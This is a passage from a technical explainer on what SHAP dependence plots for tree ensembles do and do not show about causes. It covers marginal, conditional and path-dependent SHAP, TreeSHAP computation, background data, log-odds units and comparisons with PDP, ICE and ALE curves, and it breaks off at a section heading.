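# What SHAP dependence and interaction plots can and cannot reveal about the causes behind a model's predictions

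## The difference between explaining a model and explaining the world

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the predictions of a machine learning model. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in 2017, and it is now among the most widely used methods of its kind. People usually apply it to tabular data, where each row is a case (a patient, a customer) and each column is a feature, an input variable such as age or blood pressure. For a single prediction, SHAP divides the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction among the features. Each feature's share is its SHAP value. A dependence plot has one dot per case, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis, showing whether high values of the feature go with higher or lower predictions.

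In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues trained a model on simulated data to predict which customers will renew a subscription. The dependence plot for bug reports slopes upward, meaning the model predicts a higher chance of renewal for customers who have reported more bugs. This is because people who use the product heavily and value it run into more bugs, report them, and renew. A finance department can use the model to forecast revenue, because bug reporters do renew more often. But the plot doesn't show engineers that adding bugs would increase renewals. What we can conclude from the plot depends partly on how the model learned the pattern.

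### How a tree ensemble learns

scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, part of the manual of a standard Python library, describes a decision tree as a model that predicts an outcome using simple if-then-else rules learned from data. A tree for renewals might first separate customers with three or more bug reports from the rest, then divide each group by monthly usage, and keep splitting until every customer is in a final group, called a leaf. All customers in a leaf get the same prediction, so the output changes in steps.

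One tree is rarely accurate enough. A random forest grows many deep trees, each on its own random sample of the rows and often with only a random subset of the features available at each split, and averages their outputs so that some of their errors cancel. Gradient boosting grows shallow trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds their scores to make the prediction. XGBoost, the program Dillon and colleagues used, works this way. Random forests and boosted trees are both tree ensembles, and XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* treats them as the same kind of model trained in different ways. According to scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, a boosted model has hundreds of trees, too many to interpret by inspecting each one. This is why people use summaries such as SHAP.

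The choice of splits is the step that matters for causal questions. XGBoost scores a candidate split by adding the scores of the two new leaves, then subtracting the score of the old leaf and a penalty for the extra complexity. To keep the arithmetic short, this example omits the penalty and measures fit by squared error. In an invented sample of 100 customers, 60 renewed, so predicting 0.60 for everybody gives a total squared error of 24. Of the 50 customers who reported many bugs, 39 renewed, compared with 21 of the other 50. Splitting on bug reports and predicting 0.78 for the first group and 0.42 for the second reduces the error to 20.76. The algorithm makes the split because it reduces the error, without using any information about why bug reporters renew more often.

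The penalty for complexity can push a model further from the causes of the outcome. If one feature happens to summarise several real drivers of the outcome, a model that uses only that feature is simpler than one that uses all the drivers. Dillon and colleagues warn that XGBoost may therefore rely on that feature instead of the drivers.

A feature can be useful to a model whether it is a cause of the outcome, an effect of it, or neither. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with data generated from a known causal structure with five features. A linear model fitted to the data explained 94% of the variance in the outcome, and its weights for the five features were all between 0.32 and 0.34 in absolute value (one was negative). Three of the five features do not cause the outcome, but nobody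 could identify those three from the weights.

### Three questions about one feature

Someone reading the bug plot may be asking about any of three things. The *model response* is how the model's output changes when the feature's input value changes. The *association* is how the feature and the outcome vary together in the data, for whatever reason; for example, whether customers who report many bugs renew more often than those who report few. The *causal effect* is how the real outcome would change if someone intervened to change the feature; for example, whether more customers would renew if the company got the same customers to file more reports.

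*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) classifies common measures of a feature's importance by what they measure. Correlation measures whether a feature is associated with the outcome, and SHAP measures whether it helps a model predict the outcome. Neither measures what an intervention would do. The paper simulated 500 artificial causal structures in each of eight settings and compared several measures with the true effects. SHAP's correlation with the true effects ranged from 0.34 to 0.64. Plain correlation between feature and outcome, the crudest measure tested, matched or beat SHAP in all eight settings. The data were synthetic and the paper was testing a rival method of its own, so the exact figures will not carry over to any particular dataset. They still make it hard to regard SHAP as a rough estimate of causal effects that needs only minor correction.

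Many legitimate uses of SHAP require only knowing how the model responds to its inputs. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor who gets a prediction of chronic heart disease together with its SHAP values. The doctor wants to decide whether to trust the prediction, not to learn about heart disease. Knowing that the model relies heavily on a clinically absurd feature would help with that decision, whatever the causes of heart disease may be. Günther and colleagues add that people commonly go on to misinterpret the values as insight into real-world relationships.

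### The attribute and the number typed into the model

SHAP causes confusion partly because it does have a causal interpretation, but one about the computer program rather than the world. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make this precise by giving every feature two variables. One is the real attribute of the person or object, such as the number of bugs a customer actually reported. The other is the number entered into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but anyone with access to the model can enter 9 for a customer who reported 2. If the output changes, the entered number caused the change, regardless of what causes what outside the computer.

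A feature can causally affect a model's prediction even when, in the world, the predicted outcome causes the feature. Suppose a model predicts infection from body temperature. Entering a higher temperature causes the model to output a higher probability of infection. In the patient, the infection causes the fever, so cooling the patient will not cure the infection.

Janzing and colleagues applied this separation to a technical dispute about how SHAP should leave a feature out. To measure a feature's contribution, SHAP compares predictions with and without it, filling in other values when it is left out. Marginal SHAP draws those values from background data without regard to the features that are present, while conditional SHAP draws values that are likely given those features. Janzing and colleagues argued for the marginal version because it corresponds to an intervention on the model's inputs.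 Many people therefore call it "interventional" SHAP, which wrongly suggests that it shows the effects of intervening in the world. Flaxman and colleagues point out that the argument amounts to assuming that no feature influences any other. That assumption is reasonable for the cells in an input row, since changing one leaves the rest alone, but rarely for the characteristics of real customers or patients.

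Neither marginal nor conditional SHAP necessarily shows what would happen if a feature were changed in the world. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) gives an example with age, education, seniority and salary, in which education raises seniority. Marginal SHAP fixes a person's education and fills in seniority as if education had no effect on it. Conditional SHAP lets seniority vary with education, but it also lets age vary with education because the two are correlated in the data, even though giving someone a degree does not make them older.

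### Causal graphs and interventions

Both versions leave out which variables influence which, and a causal graph supplies this information. Each variable is a point, and an arrow between two points means that the first variable directly influences the second. Every variable is a function of those with arrows into it, plus some random variation. The graph is known in a simulation, but elsewhere, as Dillon and colleagues note, people have to draw it from their knowledge of the subject and may get it wrong.

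An intervention is a change that someone imposes from outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes it as do(X = x), meaning that someone sets X to the value x, overriding whatever would normally determine it. On the graph, this deletes the arrows into X and leaves the others in place. Most of the problems with SHAP plots come from three arrangements of arrows.

A common cause, or confounder, influences two variables and so makes them correlate. For example, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and the number of swimmers, so the two rise and fall together. Neither affects the other, so banning ice cream would not change how many people swim.

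A mediator lies on the path from one variable to another. For example, exercise makes people fitter, and fitness lowers their resting pulse. Among equally fit people, exercise may show no connection with pulse, even though exercise lowers it.

A collider is a variable that two others both influence. For example, a car will not start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty. These two faults are unrelated across all cars, but they are linked among cars that will not start, because if the battery is fine, the tank is probably empty. Holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes. An analyst can accidentally do this by selecting cases based on the collider or by adding it to the model as a feature.

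### Seeing a value and setting it

A common cause is the clearest example of why association and causal effect differ. Suppose half of the 100 invented customers have a strong need for the product and half have a weak one. Need influences both bug reporting and renewal, but reporting a bug doesn't influence renewal.

| | Reported many bugs | Reported few bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong need | 36 of 40 renewed | 9 of 10 renewed |
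| Weak need | 3 of 10 renewed | 12 of 40 renewed |
| All customers | 39 of 50 renewed | 21 of 50 renewed |

Customers with a strong need renew 90% of the time, and those with a weak need renew 30% of the time, whether they report many bugs or few. In the bottom row, customers who report many bugs still renew more often, 78% against 42%, because most of them have a strong need.

Write X for bug reports, Y for renewal (1 if the customer renews, 0 if not) and Z for need. E stands for an average and P for a probability, and Σ_z means a sum over the possible values of Z. The average of Y among customers who happen to have X = x is

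E[Y | X = x] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z | X = x)

If Z is the only common cause, the average of Y after somebody sets X to x for everyone is

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

The two lines differ only in their last factor. Observing many bug reports is evidence of strong need, so the upper line weights the two levels of need 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78. Setting the number of reports doesn't change anyone's need, so the weights stay at 0.5 and 0.5, and the result is 0.60 whether there are many reports or few. The association is 0.36, but the causal effect is zero. The formulas agree when X and Z are independent, as they would be if X were randomly assigned, or when Z makes no difference to Y once X is given.

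A model that has bug reports as its only feature and fits these data well will output 0.78 or 0.42. On a dependence plot, with SHAP values in units of probability, the dots are at +0.18 and −0.18. The model response is 0.36, the same as the association, and the plot describes the model accurately. With need as a second feature, a well-fitted model will output 0.9 or 0.3 according to need alone, and its response to bug reports falls to zero, even though the customers and the association in the data are the same.

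In this second model, the response happens to equal the causal effect. A formula from Janzing and colleagues helps to show when this can happen. If someone sets one input of a model f and the remaining inputs X_rest keep their usual joint distribution, the model's average output is E[f(x, X_rest)]. This has the same form as the do-formula above, with the other features in place of Z and the model's output in place of the real outcome. The two can be equal if the model predicts well and the other features account for every common cause. Molnar and colleagues state a similar condition for the partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction when one feature is set to each value in turn for every case. They say the plot shows an average causal effect if the model performs well and the remaining features are a valid set to adjust for.

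"Valid" rules out mediators among the features as well as missing common causes. A mediator spoils the match in the opposite direction. Flaxman and colleagues simulated a chain in which one feature affects the outcome entirely through a second, and trained a boosted tree model on both. SHAP assigned the upstream feature little importance because the second feature already contained the information relevant to the prediction, even though changing the upstream feature would have changed the outcome a great deal.

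## Computing SHAP values for a tree ensemble

Computing a SHAP value requires a rule for dividing credit among the features and a way to run the model without some of them. The rule comes from game theory, and its arithmetic is undisputed. But there are several ways to run a model without some of its features, and they can produce different plots from the same model and data.

### Dividing a prediction among its features

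In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who cooperate could fairly share what they earn together. SHAP treats the features as the players and the gap between one prediction and the average prediction as the earnings. Let M be the number of features and S any subset of them. The value function v(S) is the model's output with only the features in S known. With nothing known it is the average prediction, and with everything known it is the prediction for the case in question. The SHAP value of feature i is

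φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i. |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in output when feature i becomes known after those in S. The fraction before it is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. A feature's SHAP value is therefore the average change in output when that feature becomes known, over every order in which the features could become known.

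*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates this with a small tree that scores disease risk. It outputs 80 for patients with both fever and cough, and 0 for everybody else. Equal numbers of patients have both symptoms, only a fever, only a cough, and neither, so the average output is 20. For a patient with both, SHAP divides the 60 points above that average between the two symptoms. If only the fever is known, there is an even chance of a cough, so the average output is 40. It is also 40 if only the cough is known.

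| Order in which the symptoms become known | Credit to fever | Credit to cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 40 − 20 = 20 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
| Cough, then fever | 80 − 40 = 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 30 | 30 |

Lundberg and colleagues also showed this tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points as they thought best. Most often, people split them equally. This gives the formula some support, though the tree is very simple and symmetrical.

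### What the formula guarantees

In *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues list three properties that only the Shapley formula combines. *Local accuracy* means that the average prediction plus the SHAP values equals the model's prediction (here, 20 + 30 + 30 = 80). *Missingness* means that a feature gets zero if knowing it doesn't change v, whichever other features are known. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every subset, its SHAP value does not go down.

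The older Saabas method is not consistent. It uses only one ordering of the features, the order in which the tree splits on them. In an example from Lundberg and colleagues, the tree splits on fever first, and the Saabas method gives 20 points to fever and 40 to cough. They then changed the model so that a cough adds 10 points, with or without a fever. Cough now matters more, and the new tree splits on it first. The Saabas credit for cough falls from 40 to 25, while the SHAP value for cough rises from 30 to 35.

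These guarantees apply only to v. The formula does not include the real outcome, so none of its properties can show that a feature influences that outcome. Local accuracy fixes only the total, so it would also allow 50 for fever and 10 for cough, which add up to 60. Missingness does not ensure that a feature the model ignores gets zero. As Janzing and colleagues point out, the property applies to v, and some choices of v change with a feature that the model never uses.

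A model can use a feature even when that feature's SHAP value is zero for a particular prediction. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) shows that, in a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. A patient with exactly average blood pressure therefore gets a SHAP value of zero for blood pressure, however large the weight.

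### How TreeSHAP avoids listing every subset

The number of subsets doubles with every feature added. With 100 features there are about 1.3 × 10^30, too many to go through. TreeSHAP, the algorithm Lundberg and colleagues designed for tree ensembles, computes the sum exactly without listing every subset.

The slow way to find v(S) for one tree is to start at the top and work down. At a split on a feature in S, the method follows the branch that fits the case. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went down it. The weighted average of the leaves reached is v(S). Doing this for every subset in every tree takes time O(TL2^M), where T is the number of trees and L is the largest number of leaves in any tree.

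The fast method computes v(S) by adding up contributions from each leaf. A leaf's contribution is its output multiplied by one factor for each feature on the path to it. For a feature in S, the factor is 1 if the case's value leads towards the leaf and 0 if it leads away. For a feature outside S, the factor is the share of training cases at that split that took the branch towards the leaf. In the symptom tree, only the leaf for patients with both symptoms has an output above zero. It contributes 80 × ½ × ½ = 20 when neither symptom is known, 80 × 1 × ½ = 40 when one is known, and 80 when both are known.

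*QuadraSHAP* (2026) explains that features the path never tests drop out of this product. In a tree of depth 10, a path tests at most ten features, so the other 90 do not affect that leaf. Ten features still have 1,024 subsets, but the Shapley weight of a subset depends only on its size. TreeSHAP therefore keeps one running total for each size and updates these totals at every split along the path. At the leaf, it removes each feature from the totals in turn to find that feature's share.

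If D is the depth of the deepest tree, each leaf has at most D features to take out, and each takes about D steps. An ensemble's SHAP values are the sums of its trees' SHAP values, so the total time is O(TLD²). For depth 10 and 100 features, this reduces a factor of 1.3 × 10^30 to 100. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining an XGBoost model of this size, with 1,000 trees, took 0.08 seconds. Researchers have since found faster versions. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes one from 2022 whose time for a single tree grows with LD instead of LD².

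TreeSHAP computes the Shapley values of v exactly. Weighting branches by training cases is only one way to define v, though, and another definition can give very different values.

### Filling in the absent features

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, notes that the methods in the SHAP family all aim at a Shapley division but use different value functions. Written as formulas, the marginal and conditional versions from the previous section are

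marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

Here x_S is the case's values of the features in S, and X_rest is the remaining features. The condition after the bar restricts the average to cases that match this one on the features in S. If the features are independent, the two definitions give the same value.

An example from Janzing and colleagues shows how far apart they can be. A model has two inputs but simply outputs the first, so f = x1. In the data, x1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x2 always equals x1. For a case with both equal to 1, the values are:

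| | Nothing known | x1 known | x2 known | Both known | SHAP value of x1 | SHAP value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

The two value functions differ only when x2 alone is known. Marginal SHAP then fills in x1 from all cases and gets an average of ½. Conditional SHAP uses only cases with x2 = 1, where x1 is always 1. Adding x2 first raises the conditional v from ½ to 1, while adding it after x1 leaves v unchanged. The average of these two changes gives x2 a SHAP value of ¼, even though the model never uses x2.

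Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for a linear model with weights β1 and β2, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. The conditional SHAP value of the first feature is

φ_1 = β1·x1 + (ρ/2)(β2·x1 − β1·x2)

If the model ignores x1, then β1 = 0 and φ_1 = ρβ2x1/2, so a dependence plot of x1 would show a straight sloping line even though x1 doesn't affect the model's output. With marginal SHAP, the line would be flat at zero.

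The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues used a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, so its marginal SHAP value was zero, but its conditional SHAP value was nonzero because body mass index correlates with features the model uses.

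### The dispute over the model and the data

Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with the conditional v and used the marginal v as an approximation that holds when features are independent. Aas and colleagues argued that features in observational data are rarely independent, so the resulting explanations could be very wrong even for a linear model. They developed ways to estimate the conditional v. Janzing and colleagues replied that this was a step in the wrong direction, because the marginal v was the right definition, not an approximation.

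Each group ran experiments in which its preferred version was more accurate, but the experiments could not settle the matter because each assumed the definition in dispute. Aas and colleagues measured error against the conditional values. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took a feature's true credit to be its weight multiplied by its value's distance from the average, which is exactly what marginal SHAP gives for a linear model.

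In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) offered more direct evidence for the conditional version. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The marginal SHAP value of sex was zero in the second network, while the conditional values were similar in both. An auditor who relied on marginal SHAP might conclude that the second network had stopped treating men and women differently, although its predictions had hardly changed.

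Marginal SHAP is correct to give the sex column a value of zero, since the second network no longer responds to the number in that column. But the network can get the same information from other columns, so the zero doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether information about sex affects the predictions.

In another test, Frye and colleagues generated cases with 20 features and made 1% of them outliers, in which the first five features contradicted the other fifteen. A correct explanation should therefore give those five the largest values. Marginal SHAP did not do this for a quarter of the outliers when the features had little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. Marginal SHAP combines feature values from different cases, and here those combinations themselves resembled outliers. This makes outlier detection especially hard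 for marginal SHAP, and its error rates may be lower for models that predict something else.

Chen and colleagues argued that the choice should depend on the purpose. As an example of a purpose that requires being "true to the model", they used a model that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, they replaced up to ten features with their average values, starting with the feature that had the largest SHAP value. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by marginal SHAP values. The test measured only the model's output, so it does not show that an applicant who made these changes in real life would be more likely to repay.

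"True to the Model or True to the Data?" illustrates the second purpose with the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because the conditional values gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped in favour of a correlated one. But conditional values also give credit to any other gene that correlates with a useful one, whether or not it affects the response. The conditional ranking can therefore help researchers choose genes to test in the laboratory, but it does not identify causes.

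Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Marginal SHAP then did about as well as conditional SHAP. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

Rozenfeld rejects the compromise. He shows that, for two correlated features, conditional SHAP equals the average of two causal calculations, one assuming that x1 influences x2 and the other assuming the reverse. Conditional SHAP therefore treats correlation as influence in both directions. Marginal SHAP ignores any influence between features, and Rozenfeld considers its remaining problems practical ones that better data or models could reduce.

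This is a good reason not to read conditional SHAP values causally, but a weaker objection to using them as a measure of information. Frye and colleagues trained 1,024 random forests to predict LSD use, one for every subset of ten yes-or-no features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with the conditional SHAP values of a single forest trained on all ten.

Marginal SHAP is the better choice for plotting how a model responds to its inputs. Conditional SHAP is better for measuring how much each feature reveals about the prediction, including through other features. Variants such as *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) add the causal information that both lack. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that marginal SHAP is strictly easier to compute than conditional SHAP for regression tree ensembles under a broad family of data distributions.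 The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

### Why path-dependent values vary with the shape of a tree

The version of TreeSHAP that weights each branch by the number of training cases that reach it is usually called path-dependent SHAP. It computes neither marginal nor conditional SHAP values, and it can give different values for two trees that make identical predictions.

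Suppose fever and cough tend to occur together. Of 100 invented patients, 40 have both, 40 have neither, 10 have only a fever and 10 have only a cough. The model is the same as before, with an output of 80 for both symptoms and 0 otherwise. One tree computes this by splitting on fever and then on cough, and another by splitting on cough and then on fever. For a patient with both symptoms, the calculations are:

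| | Nothing known | Fever known | Cough known | Both known | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, fever at the top | 32 | 64 | 40 | 80 | 36 | 12 |
| Path-dependent, cough at the top | 32 | 40 | 64 | 80 | 12 | 36 |
| Marginal, either tree | 32 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 24 | 24 |
| Conditional, either tree | 32 | 64 | 64 | 80 | 24 | 24 |

In the tree with fever at the top, when only the fever is known, the algorithm follows the fever branch, where 40 of 50 patients have a cough, and gets the conditional answer, 80 × 0.8 = 64. When only the cough is known, the algorithm reaches the fever split first. It weights the fever branch by the 50 patients in 100 who have a fever, ignoring that this patient coughs, and gets the marginal answer, 80 × 0.5 = 40. The feature at the top therefore gets more credit. On a dependence plot, this patient's dot for cough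 would be at 12 for this tree and at 36 for the tree with cough at the top.

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, constructed two trees that compute the same function and fit the data almost equally well. Path-dependent SHAP ranked a different feature first in each tree for a noticeable share of cases, while the marginal values were identical. More data does not solve the problem, since every number in the table would stay the same with a thousand times as many patients in the same proportions. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, prove that path-dependent values need not approach the marginal ones, however large the sample.

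These differences need not cancel out in an ensemble, even if fever is at the top of some trees and cough is at the top of others. In Frye and colleagues' random forest for predicting LSD use, TreeSHAP gave more credit than marginal SHAP to the most predictive feature and somewhat less to the others. Trees tend to split on strong predictors early, so the same features keep getting extra credit. The problem disappears only when the features are independent.

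### Which version the software computes

Path-dependent SHAP is fast and needs no data beyond the counts stored in the model. According to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026), it is the most widely used version. It is built into XGBoost (*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, 2025), so the SHAP values that XGBoost itself returns are path-dependent.

According to its documentation, TreeExplainer in the Python package shap has used a setting called "auto" by default since version 0.47 (March 2025). If the user supplies background data, this setting computes marginal SHAP, which the package calls "interventional". Otherwise, it computes path-dependent SHAP. Two analysts can therefore explain the same model with default settings and draw different plots because only one of them supplied background data. Another package, shapiq, computes path-dependent values by default. TreeExplainer has no conditional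 option, but Aas and colleagues have published an R package, shapr, that estimates conditional values.

The shap package can check that the SHAP values and the average add up to the model's output. This check catches computing errors, but it cannot show which version someone used, because both versions satisfy local accuracy. A reader has to find the version in the caption or the code.

### Choosing the background data

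Marginal SHAP compares the case being explained with each background case in turn. Seldon's *TreeSHAP*, the manual for another software package, explains the steps. A split gives its feature no credit if both cases take the same branch, but if they take different branches, the method credits the difference in output to the features responsible. A feature's SHAP value is its average credit over all background cases.

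The original symptom example has four equal groups of patients. When a patient with both symptoms is compared with someone who has neither, fever and cough get 40 points each. When the comparison is with someone who has only a fever, cough gets all 80 points, and when it is with someone who has only a cough, fever gets all 80. A comparison with another patient who has both leaves no points to divide. Averaging the four comparisons gives each symptom 30 points, as before.

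If the background contains only patients with a fever, half of whom also have a cough, the average output is 40. Cough gets the remaining 40 points and fever gets zero. The model and the patient are the same, but fever no longer distinguishes this patient from the background. Analysts should therefore choose background cases that match the comparison they want to make, such as all applicants or only approved ones, and say which they used.

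Filom and colleagues show that the mean squared error of marginal values typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of background cases. Ten times as many cases therefore cut the error to about a tenth, but take ten times as long to compute. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 background cases in their medical studies, and the shap documentation recommends 100 to 1,000.

Both Liu and colleagues and *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* report that shap uses at most 100 background cases, even when the user supplies 1,000. According to SHAP's *Release notes*, version 0.52.0 of May 2026 began to log a message when the package uses only a sample of the background data.

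### Log-odds and probabilities

A SHAP value has the same units as the model output it explains. For a yes-or-no outcome, a random forest from scikit-learn outputs a probability, but the raw output of XGBoost is in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below.

The bug-report example from the previous section illustrates the difference. Its model had a single feature and predicted renewal with probability 0.78 or 0.42. In probability units, the dots on the dependence plot were at +0.18 and −0.18. In log-odds, the two outputs are 1.27 and −0.32, and the dots are at +0.79 and −0.79. Someone who read the second plot as showing probabilities would think that reporting many bugs raised the predicted chance of renewal by 79 percentage points. The average also changes, because the mean log-odds of 0.47 correspond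 to a probability of 0.62, while the average predicted probability is 0.60.

How much a SHAP value in log-odds changes the predicted probability depends on the other features. A value of +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises the probability to 73% if the other features put it at 50%, but only to about 13% if they put it at 5%. Converting each SHAP value separately therefore gives meaningless numbers. To recover the predicted probability, one must add the model's average output and all the SHAP values in log-odds, and then convert the total.

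The shap package can also explain probabilities directly, but only with marginal SHAP. Lundberg and colleagues note that there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly for a non-linear conversion such as log-odds to probability, so their method uses an approximation. The choice of units can also change the shape of a plot. For example, two features that each add a fixed amount to the log-odds do not interact on that scale, but they do interact on the probability scale, where the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

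## Reading a dependence plot for one feature

For some models, a dependence plot shows exactly how a prediction changes as one feature changes. For others, the dots can rise from left to right even though increasing the feature would lower the prediction for a particular person.

### What the dots show

Suppose a model predicts monthly rents, and its average prediction is €1,000. On the plot for floor area, the dot for a flat of 80 square metres is at +150. This means SHAP attributes €150 of the difference between the flat's predicted rent and the average to floor area. If the predicted rent is €1,100, the other features together account for −€50. A dot at zero would not mean the model ignores floor area.

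If the dots for flats of 90 square metres are at about +200, the plot slopes upward by €50 per ten square metres. This slope compares different flats, and the larger ones may also be newer or further from the centre. Depending on the model, the slope may or may not also show how much one flat's prediction would change if its floor area changed.

The vertical spread is the difference in height between dots at the same feature value. Two flats of 80 square metres might have dots at +120 and +180. With marginal SHAP, they can differ only if the effect of floor area on the model's output depends on another feature, such as the district. This dependence is called an interaction, and the next section explains how to divide the spread among pairs of features.

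With conditional SHAP, the dots can spread out even when the model has no interactions. In Rozenfeld's formula for a linear model, the conditional SHAP value of x1 also depends on x2, so two cases with the same x1 can get different values. Path-dependent SHAP can cause the same spread when features are correlated. A reader therefore needs to know which version of SHAP produced the plot before treating spread as evidence of an interaction.

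### Three curves to compare with the dots

Three other plots show directly how a model responds when someone changes one of its inputs. The simplest is the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which follows a single case. The analyst takes one flat, enters a range of floor areas in turn, leaves its other features alone and records the predictions. For case i, with rest_i as its values of the other features, the curve is

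ICE_i(x) = f(x, rest_i)

The partial dependence plot (PDP) is the average of these curves over all n cases:

PDP(x) = (1/n) Σ_i f(x, rest_i)

Because a PDP shows an average, it can hide differences between patients. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest to predict heart disease from 11 features of 1,189 patients. One feature was ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise that can indicate a poor blood supply to the heart. The PDP rises gradually, then steeply beyond 2 mm, and levels off at a predicted probability of about 0.7. But the ICE curves diverge and cross, and some are U-shaped while others rise throughout. If the curves had been parallel, the feature would have had the same effect on every patient's prediction, and the PDP would have described them all. The paper did not test the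 model on new patients, so the example illustrates the plots and is not evidence about heart disease.

ICE curves and PDPs can both require predictions for combinations of features that hardly exist, such as a flat of 20 square metres with four bedrooms. Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of this by making only small changes to each case:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain about the same number of cases. The edges are z_0, z_1 and so on up to z_K.
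2. For each case in an interval, enter the upper edge and then the lower edge as the feature's value, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that its average height is zero.

With n_k as the number of cases in interval k, and k(x) as the interval containing x, the formula is

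ALE(x) = Σ_{k ≤ k(x)} (1/n_k) Σ_{i in interval k} [ f(z_k, rest_i) − f(z_{k−1}, rest_i) ] − constant

A flat of 80 square metres might therefore contribute only the difference between its predictions at 78 and 82.

ALE's advantage over the PDP can be large when features are strongly correlated. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, simulated an outcome equal to x1 + x2²/2 + x1x2 plus noise, with a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x2. They trained a well-tuned XGBoost model on 1,250 cases and compared its PDP and ALE curves for x1 with those computed from the true formula. The mean squared error was 0.28 for the PDP and 0.016 for ALE. For a smooth statistical model fitted to the same kind of data, the PDP's error was 0.005. This suggests that the PDP did badly because XGBoost predicted poorly for combinations of x1 and x2 that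 were rare in its training data.

| Plot | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| PDP | The average response, when features are only weakly correlated | Averages away interactions and can use unrealistic combinations |
| ICE | Finding out whether cases respond differently | Becomes unreadable with many cases and can use unrealistic combinations |
| ALE | The average response to small changes, when features are correlated | Needs enough cases in every interval and is hard to interpret with strong interactions |
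| SHAP dependence plot | The credit a feature gets across real cases | Heights and slopes need not match the model's response |

### When the dots match the PDP exactly

A model is additive if its output is a constant plus a separate function of each feature:

f(x) = c + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + … + g_M(x_M)

With marginal SHAP, making feature j known then changes the value function v by the same amount whichever features S are already known:

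v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) = g_j(x_j) − E[g_j(X_j)]

The other terms are the same before and after, so they cancel. The SHAP value is a weighted average of these identical changes, so it equals g_j(x_j) − E[g_j(X_j)]. The PDP of feature j is g_j(x_j) plus a constant, so subtracting the PDP's average gives the same expression. The dots therefore lie exactly on the centred PDP, with no vertical spread, even if the features are correlated.

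*SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) proves that a feature's dependence plot matches its PDP up to a vertical shift if the model is additive in that feature, even if other features interact with each other. A boosted model whose trees each have a single split is additive in every feature, because each tree uses only one feature. Günther and colleagues trained a model of 300 such trees on heart disease data. In the dependence plot for age, the dots lay on a line that matched how one patient's prediction changed as the researchers varied that patient's age.

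In an additive model, the difference in height between two points on the plot is the change in the prediction when the feature moves from one value to the other. If the rent model were additive, changing the entry for floor area from 80 to 90 square metres would raise any flat's predicted rent by €50. This holds only on the scale on which the SHAP values were computed, such as log-odds or probability.

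### A product of two features

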